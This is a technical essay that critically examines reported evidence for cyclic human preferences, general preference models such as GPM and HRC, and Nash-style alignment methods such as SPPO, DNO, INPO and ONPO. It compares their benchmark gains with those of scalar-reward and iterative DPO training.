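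The paper's abstract compares the BT model's performance to random guessing, but the comparison holds for only one of the four sets. A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a scalar reward can score at most 66.7% on such data. The BT model came fairly close to that limit on the other three sets.

GPM's perfect score confirms that it can learn cycles, but not that people have cyclic preferences, because these cycles depend on changing the rating criterion between pairs. The test is also easier than modelling real preferences. Every triple in these data sets is a cycle, so any two comparisons in a triple determine the third. The test therefore can't show whether GPM can distinguish cycles from rankings and labelling errors, as a model of real preferences would have to. The test also wasn't fully separate from training, because the developers measured accuracy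 on the training data set, though on different comparison pairs.

An appendix to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* presents two UltraFeedback triples as cycles that occur without any change of criterion. In the first, about an arts centre in Mississippi, it argues that some evaluators might prefer response A to B, some B to C, and others C to A. That would be disagreement between people, and the paper doesn't report asking any evaluators. The printed ratings don't form a cycle either, because C scores higher than B on three of the four qualities, and higher than A on two, lower on one and the same on one. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, the proposed cycle needs A to beat B, but B has the higher rating on three of the four qualities.

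### A benchmark that a scalar could pass

The RewardBench results come from GPM and BT models trained on more natural data, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs called Skywork. With Gemma-2B-it as the starting model, GPM averaged 82.29% accuracy and BT averaged 74.85%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPM averaged 91.90% and BT averaged 90.56%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that the gains were largest in Chat and Chat-Hard, and suggests that these categories may involve more complex preferences.

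RewardBench, however, gives no advantage to a model that can represent cycles. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A scalar reward that gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one would get every item right. It could fail only if the same response to a prompt were chosen in one pair and rejected in another. With one pair per prompt this can't happen, and neither can a cycle, which needs at least three comparisons. GPM's lead must therefore come from how well each model learns and generalises.

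Cycles in the training data could still distort the fitted scalar reward and make it less accurate on new pairs. That would require the Skywork data to contain linked comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives no evidence that the data does.

Reading two responses together may explain why pairwise models succeed, but it can't explain GPM's success, because GPM processes each response separately. GPM may instead benefit from having somewhat more capacity than a BT model, since it produces several outputs per response and has a gate that depends on the prompt. Its fixed vector length may also act as regularisation, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

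Tests of GPM's design support the regularisation explanation for the larger model. With the fixed length, the four versions of GPM, which used two, four, six and eight numbers per response, averaged 91.7%. Without it, they averaged 90.5%, slightly below the BT model, even though they could still represent cycles. The smaller model showed no such effect. Its four versions averaged 81.0% with the fixed length and 81.6% without it, well above the BT model in both cases.

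The smaller model's large gain seems to be due more to a weak baseline. GPM's training loss divides scores by 0.1, but the formula given for the BT loss does not. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model on Skywork data, dividing scores by 0.1 for both.

| Starting model and study | BT (%) | Best GPM (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
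| Gemma-2B-it, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

Between the two studies, the Gemma-based BT model improved by almost five points, while GPM with vectors of the same size stayed about the same. The different loss may not explain all of the improvement, since other training details could also have differed. Either way, most of the original gap was not due to a limit of scalar rewards.

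Training data can make an even bigger difference. In the Chat category, the BT model based on Gemma scored 67.3% in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and 95.0% in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, who trained on different data. That 27.7-point difference is more than twice GPM's 12-point gain in the category.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, which adds a BT reward to a GPM score:

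s(y ≻ y' | x) = [r(y) − r(y')] + v(y)ᵀ W v(y').

W is again skew-symmetric. The first term is meant to hold the ranking and the second term the cyclic part, as in the split described earlier. Any set of pairwise scores can be split this way by using each response's average score against all the others as its reward. Subtracting the differences between these rewards from the scores leaves a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. In the 120-degree cycle above, all the averages are zero, so the whole score is cyclic. Under a BT model, the cyclic part is zero.

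Huang and colleagues add a separate reward because GPM with two numbers per response cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all its members. A response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Four numbers are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other the ranking. Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. But their proof considers only one placement of the cycle's vectors, and their own four-number construction can represent the same cycle along with such a response.

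A test of the combined pattern used artificial data from UltraFeedback, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. HRC found the dominant response sooner than a four-number GPM and reached higher final accuracy.

The differences were small on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which a model must usually pick the best of four responses. With Gemma-2B-it, the best HRC model averaged 57.6%, the best GPM 56.4% and BT 55.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. A scalar reward could represent these labels too, by giving every correct response a higher score than every incorrect one.

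Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. With the larger model, HRC scored 74.51% in this category, while BT and the better GPM both scored 73.53%. All the published Ties scores are consistent with a set of 102 questions and, if so, HRC led by one question.

### How large is the cyclic part?

HRC has a separate term for the cyclic part of people's preferences, so it could in principle measure how large that part is. Huang and colleagues do not report the term's size on real data, how often it changes which response wins, or how many triples of real responses the trained model ranks in a cycle.

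They do report that the term isn't purely cyclic. In theory, its vectors should average to zero. In the model based on Gemma-2B-it, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53 when each individual vector has length 1. To see why this matters, call the average m and write each vector as v = m + u. The supposedly cyclic score then splits into

vᵀWv' = (uᵀWm − u'ᵀWm) + uᵀWu'.

The bracket is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, so it is another scalar reward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may capture some of the ranking, so even its full size would overstate how cyclic the preferences are.

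### Training chat models with the new signals

A better preference model may not produce a better chat model, so Huang and colleagues also used each preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with SPPO, one of the Nash-style methods. They also tried a variant called DSPPO, which changes the balance between HRC's two terms from round to round. The table gives the results after the third round. In each cell, the first figure is for preference models based on Gemma-2B-it and the second is for those based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4o-mini, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the standard GPT-4 Turbo judge.

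| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC win rate, %) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| BT with SPPO | 40.1 / 40.6 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM with SPPO | 40.3 / 41.1 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC with SPPO | 43.0 / 40.6 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC with DSPPO | 44.8 / 41.9 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

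The three SPPO rows are close to the experiment that the case against scalar rewards needs, because they change the preference model and keep the training method fixed. Most of the improvement over the starting model is already there with a BT reward. With the smaller preference models, HRC adds another 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. With the larger ones, it adds 0.1 and 0.9. A larger scalar model is no more able to represent a cycle than a smaller one, so an advantage that came from cycles should have survived the change. GPM, which can also represent cycles, does worse than BT on Arena-Hard with the larger preference model and on MT-Bench with both. (Its developers' own experiments found higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval, but with longer answers.)

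HRC with DSPPO has the best scores in most columns. Huang and colleagues checked the AlpacaEval result for the larger preference models with two other judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and HRC with DSPPO again came first, GPM second and BT third. They also trained a stronger model, Gemma-2-9B-it, whose length-controlled win rate reached 52.2% with HRC and DSPPO, against 48.8% with BT and SPPO. That comparison changed both the preference model and the training method, so it can't separate their effects.

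DSPPO's own formula makes it doubtful that the cyclic term is responsible for these gains. In round t, the score is

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · s_ranking + (1 − λ/√t) · s_cyclic.

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1, reasoning that a model should learn general quality before finer distinctions. This gives the cyclic term a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking term gets 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The best-performing method therefore starts with a purely scalar reward and keeps the cyclic term below half its normal weight in every round.

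With the larger preference model, the length-controlled win rate was 41.9% at λ = 1, 40.6% at λ = 0, where both terms keep their normal weight, and 38.7% at λ = −1, which favours the cyclic term. At λ = 2, the cyclic term has a negative weight in all three rounds, so training works against the cycles that HRC is supposed to capture. The win rate there was 40.2%, only 0.4 points below the result with normal weights. If cycles were an important part of what people want from a chat model, training against them should have lowered the win rate more. The evidence is not entirely one-sided, because the raw win rate was highest at λ = 0, and changing λ also changes the weight of the ranking term.

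## What Nash-style training computes

The third premise in the case against scalar rewards is that Nash-style training repairs their failures. For this to be true, training needs both an accurate preference model, which only compares responses, and a procedure that turns those comparisons into a policy no other policy can beat. The proofs behind Nash-MD, SPPO, DNO and INPO describe such procedures, but the versions developers run depart from the proofs in several ways. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry (BT) model, even the exact procedures are a form of scalar-reward training.

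### The preference game

The theory treats alignment as a game. Two players each choose a policy, the two policies answer the same prompts, and each player's payoff is the share of comparisons that its policy wins. A Nash policy has the best guaranteed payoff:

π* = argmax_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

Neither player has an advantage in this game, so nobody can guarantee winning more than half the comparisons. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that there is always a policy that guarantees at least half. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, this policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that gave A more often, and the other two equally often, would lose to one that always gave C.

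Munos and colleagues also define a version with a KL penalty for each player, in which the payoff to π is

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty and π_ref is again the reference model. This version of the game has exactly one Nash policy.

The formula for that policy follows from the solution of the RLHF objective given earlier. Let P(y ≻ π') be the probability that response y beats a response drawn from π'. Against a fixed opponent π', a player wants to maximise the average of this win rate minus a KL penalty. That is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π') / τ). In equilibrium both players use the same policy, which gives

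π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ).

(The sign ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formulas in this section also leave out the prompt x.)

The Nash policy therefore depends on one number per response, just as a scalar-reward policy does. But this number changes whenever the policy changes, because it measures how well the response does against the policy's own responses.

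### One update, four algorithms

Since π* appears on both sides of its own formula, the algorithms approach it by repeated updates. Their papers use different notation, but all four updates have the form

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π'_t)).

Here π_t is the policy in round t, π'_t is its opponent in that round, and η is the step size. The first two factors pull the policy back towards the reference model, and the last one raises the probability of responses that do well against the opponent. If the opponent is the current policy and τ is positive, the update leaves only π* unchanged.

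In Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method), the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, proportional to π_t^(1 − ητ) · π_ref^(ητ). The other three algorithms, SPPO, DNO and INPO, use the current policy as its own opponent. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gets SPPO by setting τ to 0, which removes the pull towards a fixed reference model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same update for DNO. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gets INPO by keeping τ above 0.

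A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to apply these updates exactly, so each method trains the model to approximate its update.

Nash-MD does this with reinforcement learning. The current model writes one response and the mixture writes another, and the preference model compares them. A gradient step then makes the first response more likely if its win probability, minus a KL term, is above one half, and less likely if it is below. Munos and colleagues tested several mixtures on a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. A policy trained against a mixture with one-eighth weight on the starting model won 59% of comparisons against a policy trained purely against itself, and 84% against one trained only against the starting model. They used the same training settings for every policy and did not present the results as a fair comparison of methods.

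SPPO turns the update into a prediction problem. Taking logarithms of the update with τ = 0 gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 and minimises the squared error:

(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))².

P̂ is an estimate of the win rate. A response that wins more than half its comparisons should become more probable, and one that wins fewer should become less probable. The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a small pairwise model, estimates their win rates by comparing each response with all five. Only the responses with the highest and lowest average scores go into training.

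DNO avoids Z in the same way as DPO, by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt. Its loss trains the model so that

σ((1/η) · [log(π(y₁) / π_t(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π_t(y₂))])

matches the target σ(P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t)). This resembles the DPO loss, except that the target is a probability based on two win rates, while DPO uses a definite winner and loser.

INPO also works with pairs but doesn't estimate win rates. The current model writes two responses, a preference model picks a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and training minimises

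(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)².

Here h is the log of the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l), minus the same log ratio for the reference model (weighted by ητ) and for the current policy (weighted by 1 − ητ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, for randomly drawn pairs, this loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates. This is because h is a difference between two terms, one for each response. In the average over many pairs, each response's term is multiplied by how often that response wins overall, so the wins and losses add up to the win rate.

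### DNO in practice

DNO-Prct is the practical version of DNO. In each round, the current model, π_t, generates several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4, a stronger teacher, supplies another. GPT-4 also judges the responses. The algorithm ranks them by win rate, keeps only pairs whose win rates differ by a large margin, and trains on those pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using π_t as the reference model.

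Rosset and colleagues explain why the DPO loss might be an adequate substitute. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 1, and the target in DNO is at most σ(1), or about 73%. The target in DPO is always 100%. Multiplying all the win rates by a constant brings the two targets closer together, and rescaling the step size to match leaves the ideal update unchanged. If the constant is 10, a difference of 0.5 in win rate gives a target of σ(5), or 99.3%. A smaller difference would need a larger constant, which makes learning less efficient, so DNO-Prct drops pairs with small differences.

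Rosset and colleagues concede that these choices make DNO-Prct seem similar to running DPO iteratively, and Wu and colleagues describe it as essentially the same as iterative DPO. DNO-Prct differs from the recipe of Dong and colleagues, which has no teacher responses and always uses the original SFT model as the reference. But a scalar-reward method could add teacher responses or update the reference model.

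Wu and colleagues also note that in the DNO experiments, GPT-4 gave each response a numerical score, and the training pairs came from those scores. A set of scores can't contain a cycle, so the resulting model's improvement can't have come from a preference signal that represented cycles.

### What the proofs cover

All four algorithms come with a proof about Nash policies, but none of the proofs covers the version that developers run.

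| Algorithm | Policy the proof covers | Main departures in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | The last one | Approximate mixture with a constant weight; gradient steps |
| SPPO | The average over all rounds | Last policy kept; best and worst of five responses; fixed value for log Z |
| DNO | The average over all rounds | DPO loss; large-margin pairs; teacher responses; best policy on validation data kept |
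| INPO | The average over all rounds | Last policy kept; best and worst of eight responses |

The average policy answers by picking one of the policies from training at random and using it. Deploying it would require storing all of those models, so developers keep a single model instead. In games with cycles, however, the individual policies may circle around the Nash policy without settling, even as their average approaches it.

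Rosset and colleagues offer another reason to keep a single model. Each exact DNO update produces a policy that beats the one before it. This is true, but a model can beat its predecessor every time without improving overall. In the 70% cycle, a model that always gives A could switch to C, then to B, and then back to A, winning 70% of the comparisons with its predecessor at each step.

Nash-MD is the only one of the four whose main proof covers the last policy. After T updates, that policy's KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). If τ is 0.1, this bound falls to 1 after about 800 updates. The proof assumes that the policy is a table listing the probability of every response, that the preference function is known and that updates are exact.

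The practical version changes the opponent as well. Drawing whole responses from the mixture would require summing over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time. This gives a different distribution over whole responses, and they leave its effect to future work. They also keep the weight on the reference model constant, whereas in the proof it shrinks towards zero. With a constant weight, training can settle on a policy that is best against the mixture but not generally best against itself.

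SPPO's average policy is guaranteed to approach a Nash policy at a rate of 1/√T if the model fits each update exactly and the step size shrinks as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. Wu and colleagues train for three rounds with a step size of η = 1,000. With this step size, the inequality behind their theorem guarantees a minimum win rate of less than 0.1% against the strongest opponent, whereas a Nash policy would have 50%. The theorem therefore provides almost no information about how good the trained model is.

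In the 70% cycle, exact updates at this step size can produce a final policy that is easier to beat than the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Against this model, A wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 40% and C wins 56%. The first update therefore moves almost all the probability to C. The second moves it to B, which beats C, and the third leaves it there. The final policy loses 70% of its comparisons to one that always gives A, whereas no opponent could beat the starting model more than 56% of the time. The theorem covers the average of the first three policies, which would lose at most 53% of its comparisons to any opponent.

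Real training doesn't behave like this, because it stops far short of the exact update. At η = 1,000, a response with an estimated win rate of 80% has a target log-ratio of 300, which would make it e^300 times as probable as before. Such a target probably serves more as a direction for training than as a value the model will reach.

Replacing log Z with η/2 is another approximation. Wu and colleagues derive this value by assuming a very large number of responses, with preferences between them decided by coin flips. They calculate that a strict ranking would need a value close to η at their step size, and they chose η/2 partly because human preferences can be intransitive. But when Z is computed from only five responses with η = 1,000, (log Z)/η is always within 0.002 of the highest win rate among them, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. With the exact value, the best response would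 gain little probability and the others would lose a lot. With η/2, training also strongly raises the probability of the best response, which may be useful but is unrelated to whether preferences are cyclic.

The win-rate estimates themselves seem to matter little. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the best and worst responses instead of all five, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval changed by less than 0.3 points.

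INPO has a similar guarantee for its average policy, also at a rate of 1/√T, but the experiments train for three rounds and keep the last policy. The proof assumes exact win rates, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of limited data to future work. Their argument for using simple winner and loser labels requires two responses drawn at random from the current policy. In the experiments, the current model writes eight responses, and a knockout tournament picks the best and the worst. This takes far fewer comparisons than estimating every win rate, but the selected pairs aren't random, so the argument doesn't apply to them. If the preferences among the eight responses include a cycle, the winner may also depend on the tournament bracket.

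### Training without cycles

If one response beats every other and there is no KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives that response. A policy that maximises a scalar reward does the same if that response has the highest reward.

With a KL penalty the two objectives can lead to different policies, even if the BT model is exactly right. Under that model, the win rate of y against a policy π is

P(y ≻ π) = Σ_y' π(y') · σ(r(y) − r(y')).

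Each term in the sum increases with r(y), so a response with a higher reward always has a higher win rate. The win rate stays between 0 and 1, however large the reward becomes. A Nash update under the BT model is therefore ordinary scalar-reward optimisation with a transformed reward that preserves the order of the responses but compresses large differences between them.

The squashing roughly rescales small differences in reward. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so a reward difference of 0.1 changes the win rate by about 0.025. Setting τ to a quarter of β compensates for this, and the two methods then produce similar policies. The table compares them for β = 1 and τ = 0.25, with three responses A, B and C. In the first two rows, the reference model gives each response a third of the time. In the last row, it gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

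| Preferences | Scalar-reward policy: A / B / C (%) | Regularised Nash policy: A / B / C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BT with rewards 2, 1, 0 | 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0 | 62.0 / 25.6 / 12.4 |
| BT with rewards 10, 1, 0 | over 99.9 / under 0.1 / under 0.1 | 78.8 / 11.7 / 9.6 |
| 70% cycle | 60.0 / 30.0 / 10.0 | 64.7 / 20.7 / 14.6 |

Raising A's reward from 2 to 10 makes the scalar-reward policy give A almost every time. The Nash policy changes much less, because A already won most of its comparisons and its win rate can't exceed 100%. In general, the KL-regularised Nash policy can't change the ratio between the probabilities of two responses by more than a factor of e^(1/τ), which is about 55 here, while the scalar-reward policy has no such limit.

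This difference could easily affect a benchmark score. For example, it could help if a reward model scored some responses far too high. But the preferences in the first two rows contain no cycles, so such an improvement would not show that scalar rewards cannot represent what people want. Developers could get the same effect by squashing a scalar reward themselves.

The conflict between reward and wins can also be slight. In an example from Munos and colleagues with a restricted set of policies, the policy that maximises wins beats the one that maximises reward in only 50.5% of comparisons.

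In practice, even the squashing often disappears. Iterative DPO uses its reward model only to choose the best and worst responses, so the size of the reward doesn't enter the loss. INPO uses its preference model in the same way. If that model followed the BT formula and always picked the response with the higher reward, INPO's tournament would select the same best and worst responses as iterative DPO. SPPO would select them too, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest average score against the others. The methods would then differ only in how they trained on these pairs.

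One difference is the shape of the loss. Write a for log(π(y_w)/π_t(y_w)) divided by η, and b for the same quantity for the loser. If the preference model is certain and only the two responses enter the loss, SPPO minimises

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)².

DPO with the same reference model and scale would minimise −log σ(a − b), which depends only on the gap between a and b. Suppose training makes both responses less probable, so that a = −1 and b = −3. The gap is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.13. If instead a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the gap is 1 and the DPO loss is higher, at 0.31. SPPO reverses the order, with a loss of 8.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Wu and colleagues consider this an important advantage of SPPO, since DPO can widen the gap without making the preferred response more likely.

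Like the DPO loss, the INPO loss depends only on a gap, but it is smallest when the gap equals η/2 and rises if the gap widens further. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, although more and more slowly. For pairs whose labels are always certain, INPO's squared loss therefore limits how far training can push the two responses apart.

The methods also differ in which model they keep the policy close to. Dong and colleagues' recipe for iterative DPO uses the SFT model in every round. SPPO uses the policy from the previous round, so the policy can move further from the SFT model each time. INPO uses both. Any of these choices would work with a scalar reward, and Zhang and colleagues also ran INPO with one.

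### What changes when there is a cycle

In the last row of the table, the form of the preference signal does matter. A BT reward fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives A, B and C the same score, so the scalar-reward policy stays at the reference model. The Nash policy gives B less often, because B loses to A, the most common response, and gives C more often, because C beats A.

Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash policy is also more stable in such cases. They describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When the groups are the same size, the Nash policy gives each of three responses a third of the time. A small change in the size of one group changes these shares slightly, but it makes the policy that maximises a BT reward switch from always giving one response to always giving another.

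The jump happens only without a KL penalty. If one group shrinks from 33.3% of people to 30.3%, the fitted rewards are about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the scalar-reward policy gives them 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the time. The unregularised Nash policy gives them 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. Since developers nearly always use a KL penalty or stop training early, the contrast will usually be much smaller than the example suggests.

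A Nash update also doesn't need a general preference function to respond to a cycle, because it uses only P(y ≻ π'_t), the win rate of each response y against the policy π'_t. Wu and colleagues say that this win rate is exactly the reward that SPPO maximises. They also say that REBEL, which trains on reward differences, becomes nearly the same as SPPO when the reward is a win rate.

A scalar reward model can supply these win rates if developers refit it in every round. Munos and colleagues prove that a BT reward fitted to enough pairs of responses from a policy π reproduces each response's true win rate against π, even if the BT model is wrong about individual comparisons. They use this result to support their objection that a fitted reward depends on its training pairs, but it also means a refitted scalar reward would give the same exact update as a general preference model.

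Suppose that, in the same 70% cycle, a policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The BT rewards that best fit pairs drawn from this policy are about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and 0.66 for C. They imply that B beats C only 34% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Yet averaged over the policy's own responses, they give the correct win rates of 54% for A, 40% for B and 56% for C. An update based on these rewards would therefore lower B and raise A and C, exactly as an update based on the true preferences would.

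Iterative DPO usually keeps one reward model for all rounds instead of refitting it, which would require new preference labels each time. In theory, a general preference model doesn't need new labels each round, although Munos and colleagues note that with limited data it may also depend on which responses it was trained on.

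## The reported gains on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Nash-style training has produced some large improvements in benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues used three rounds of SPPO to raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 38.8%, above Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.4%) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3%). Rosset and colleagues reached 33% with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DNO, and a version of Llama-3-8B trained with ONPO, a 2025 method, reached 48.6%.

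These figures show that the methods improve scores, but not that dropping the scalar reward is the reason. Testing that requires comparing the methods with iterative DPO, using the same starting model, prompts and source of labels.

Munos and colleagues made no such comparison of Nash-MD for chat. They tested it against an RLHF baseline on summarising short Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set, a much narrower task than answering whatever a user asks.

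### Gains over the starting model

The best-known DNO result comes from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 22 points, and its raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, even after controlling for length, but this compares the initial raw win rate with the final length-controlled one.

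This run took six rounds and about 600,000 prompts. The average response grew from 1,174 to 2,683 characters. The model's MT-Bench score started at 6.88, peaked at 7.42 in the second round, and ended at 6.97, only slightly above where it began. Two more passes of ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the same starting model's score to 7.13.

Rosset and colleagues also ran a smaller, more controlled experiment with the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. After three rounds, DNO reached an LC win rate of 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for offline DPO and 16.2% for SPIN, which always treats the teacher's response as the better one. None of the baselines was iterative DPO with a scalar reward. Rosset and colleagues cite DNO's lead over offline DPO as evidence for training on fresh responses, which a scalar-reward method can also do.

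GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled DNO's training pairs and wrote some of the responses, is also AlpacaEval's baseline and judge. A model that learned GPT-4 Turbo's preferences would score well on this benchmark even if a scalar reward could represent those preferences perfectly.

### Leads without a better preference signal

The SPPO experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 come closer to a controlled test. Wu and colleagues trained this model with SPPO, iterative DPO and an iterative version of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Each method ran for three rounds, with a third of the UltraFeedback prompts in each. For all three methods, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, chose the best and worst of five responses. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts to select each method's training settings.

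After the first round, SPPO had an LC win rate of 24.8%, one point more than DPO and IPO. It then rose to 26.9% and 28.5%, while DPO went to 24.2% and 22.3%, and IPO fell to 21.1% and 20.1%. SPPO's final lead over DPO was therefore 6.2 points, or 4.3 points over DPO's best round. (The paper's text credits IPO with 25.45%, but no IPO score in its results table is above 23.8%.)

SPPO's lead is smaller against a DPO model trained by the company Snorkel. Snorkel had already put the same base model through three rounds of iterative DPO with PairRM, and Wu and colleagues split the prompts the same way. Snorkel's model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval, about four points above Wu and colleagues' own DPO run and 2.1 points below SPPO. SPPO also led it by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard and by 0.01 on MT-Bench. The raw AlpacaEval win rates were almost the same, at 30.2% for Snorkel's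 model and 31.0% for SPPO, though Snorkel's responses were longer, averaging 2,736 characters against SPPO's 2,163.

PairRM labelled the pairs for all these models, so the comparison tests the training loss, not the preference signal. If PairRM's preferences contained cycles, the DPO models learned from the same cyclic labels. SPPO also used PairRM's estimated win rates, but these seem to have made little difference.

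SPPO did less well when PairRM compared the finished models with one another. It beat DPO but lost to IPO in the final round, whereas a Nash policy for PairRM would not have lost. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO benefited from PairRM's bias towards long responses, which is plausible because IPO's responses averaged 2,760 characters. But if PairRM rewards length, its Nash policy probably writes long responses too. SPPO may therefore have done better on AlpacaEval because it stopped short of the equilibrium it was meant to approach.

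Cycles are an even less likely explanation for the results of Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO). Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a different group from SPPO's developers, extend the preference game from two players to many. They argue that a single opponent cannot reflect the variety of real preferences. In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the model, and they enter the training loss as additional reference models. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, the loss compares

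log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − Σ_j λ_j · log(π_j(y_w) / π_j(y_l))

with a target gap, where π_j is an earlier model and λ_j its weight. Using only the initial model as π_j, together with DPO's choice of loss and target, gives ordinary DPO. Much of what distinguishes the practical method is therefore which models it keeps the policy close to, and how closely.

MNPO's preference labels came from a scalar reward model called ArmoRM, so they can't contain cycles. Even so, after three rounds of training starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, MNPO led DPO by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, 6.6 on Arena-Hard and 0.16 on MT-Bench. If those gains are real, something in the training procedure helped even though the preference signal was scalar. The MNPO paper also describes tuning as critical, with the best settings changing between rounds.

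### Larger leads, looser comparisons

The biggest leads over iterative DPO belong to ONPO, or Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, developed it from their earlier method, INPO. ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy π' alongside the current policy π_t. It first updates the auxiliary policy with each response's win rate against the current one:

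π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

It then predicts that the win rates will be about the same in the next round, and takes a second step on that basis:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

If successive policies are similar, the prediction will be nearly right. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy then approaches a Nash policy at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the ordinary update. Their theorem uses a step size η of at most 1/2, but in their experiments they use values between about 67 and 200 and keep the last policy instead of the average. With exact updates, that last policy has taken the final round's step twice, so part of ONPO's gain might come from more training on the same pairs.

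Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-SFT, a version of Llama-3-8B given only supervised fine-tuning. The training pairs came from the same kind of knockout tournament as in INPO, with an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model as judge. ONPO beat iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 10.8 points with Mistral and 20.3 with Llama. It also beat INPO on every benchmark except Arena-Hard with Llama, where INPO led by 0.6 points.

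The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the DPO baseline also used the pairwise model. It cites the recipe of Dong and colleagues, in which a scalar reward model ranks the responses. If the baseline followed that recipe, the comparison changed both the loss and the preference signal, so their effects can't be separated.

Dong and colleagues also trained a model with DPO from a similar starting point. It scored 3.0 points higher than the DPO baseline on AlpacaEval and 2.8 points lower on Arena-Hard. Its MT-Bench score of 8.46 was higher than ONPO's 8.40, so ONPO would have no lead on MT-Bench if this model were the baseline, though it would still have a large lead on AlpacaEval.

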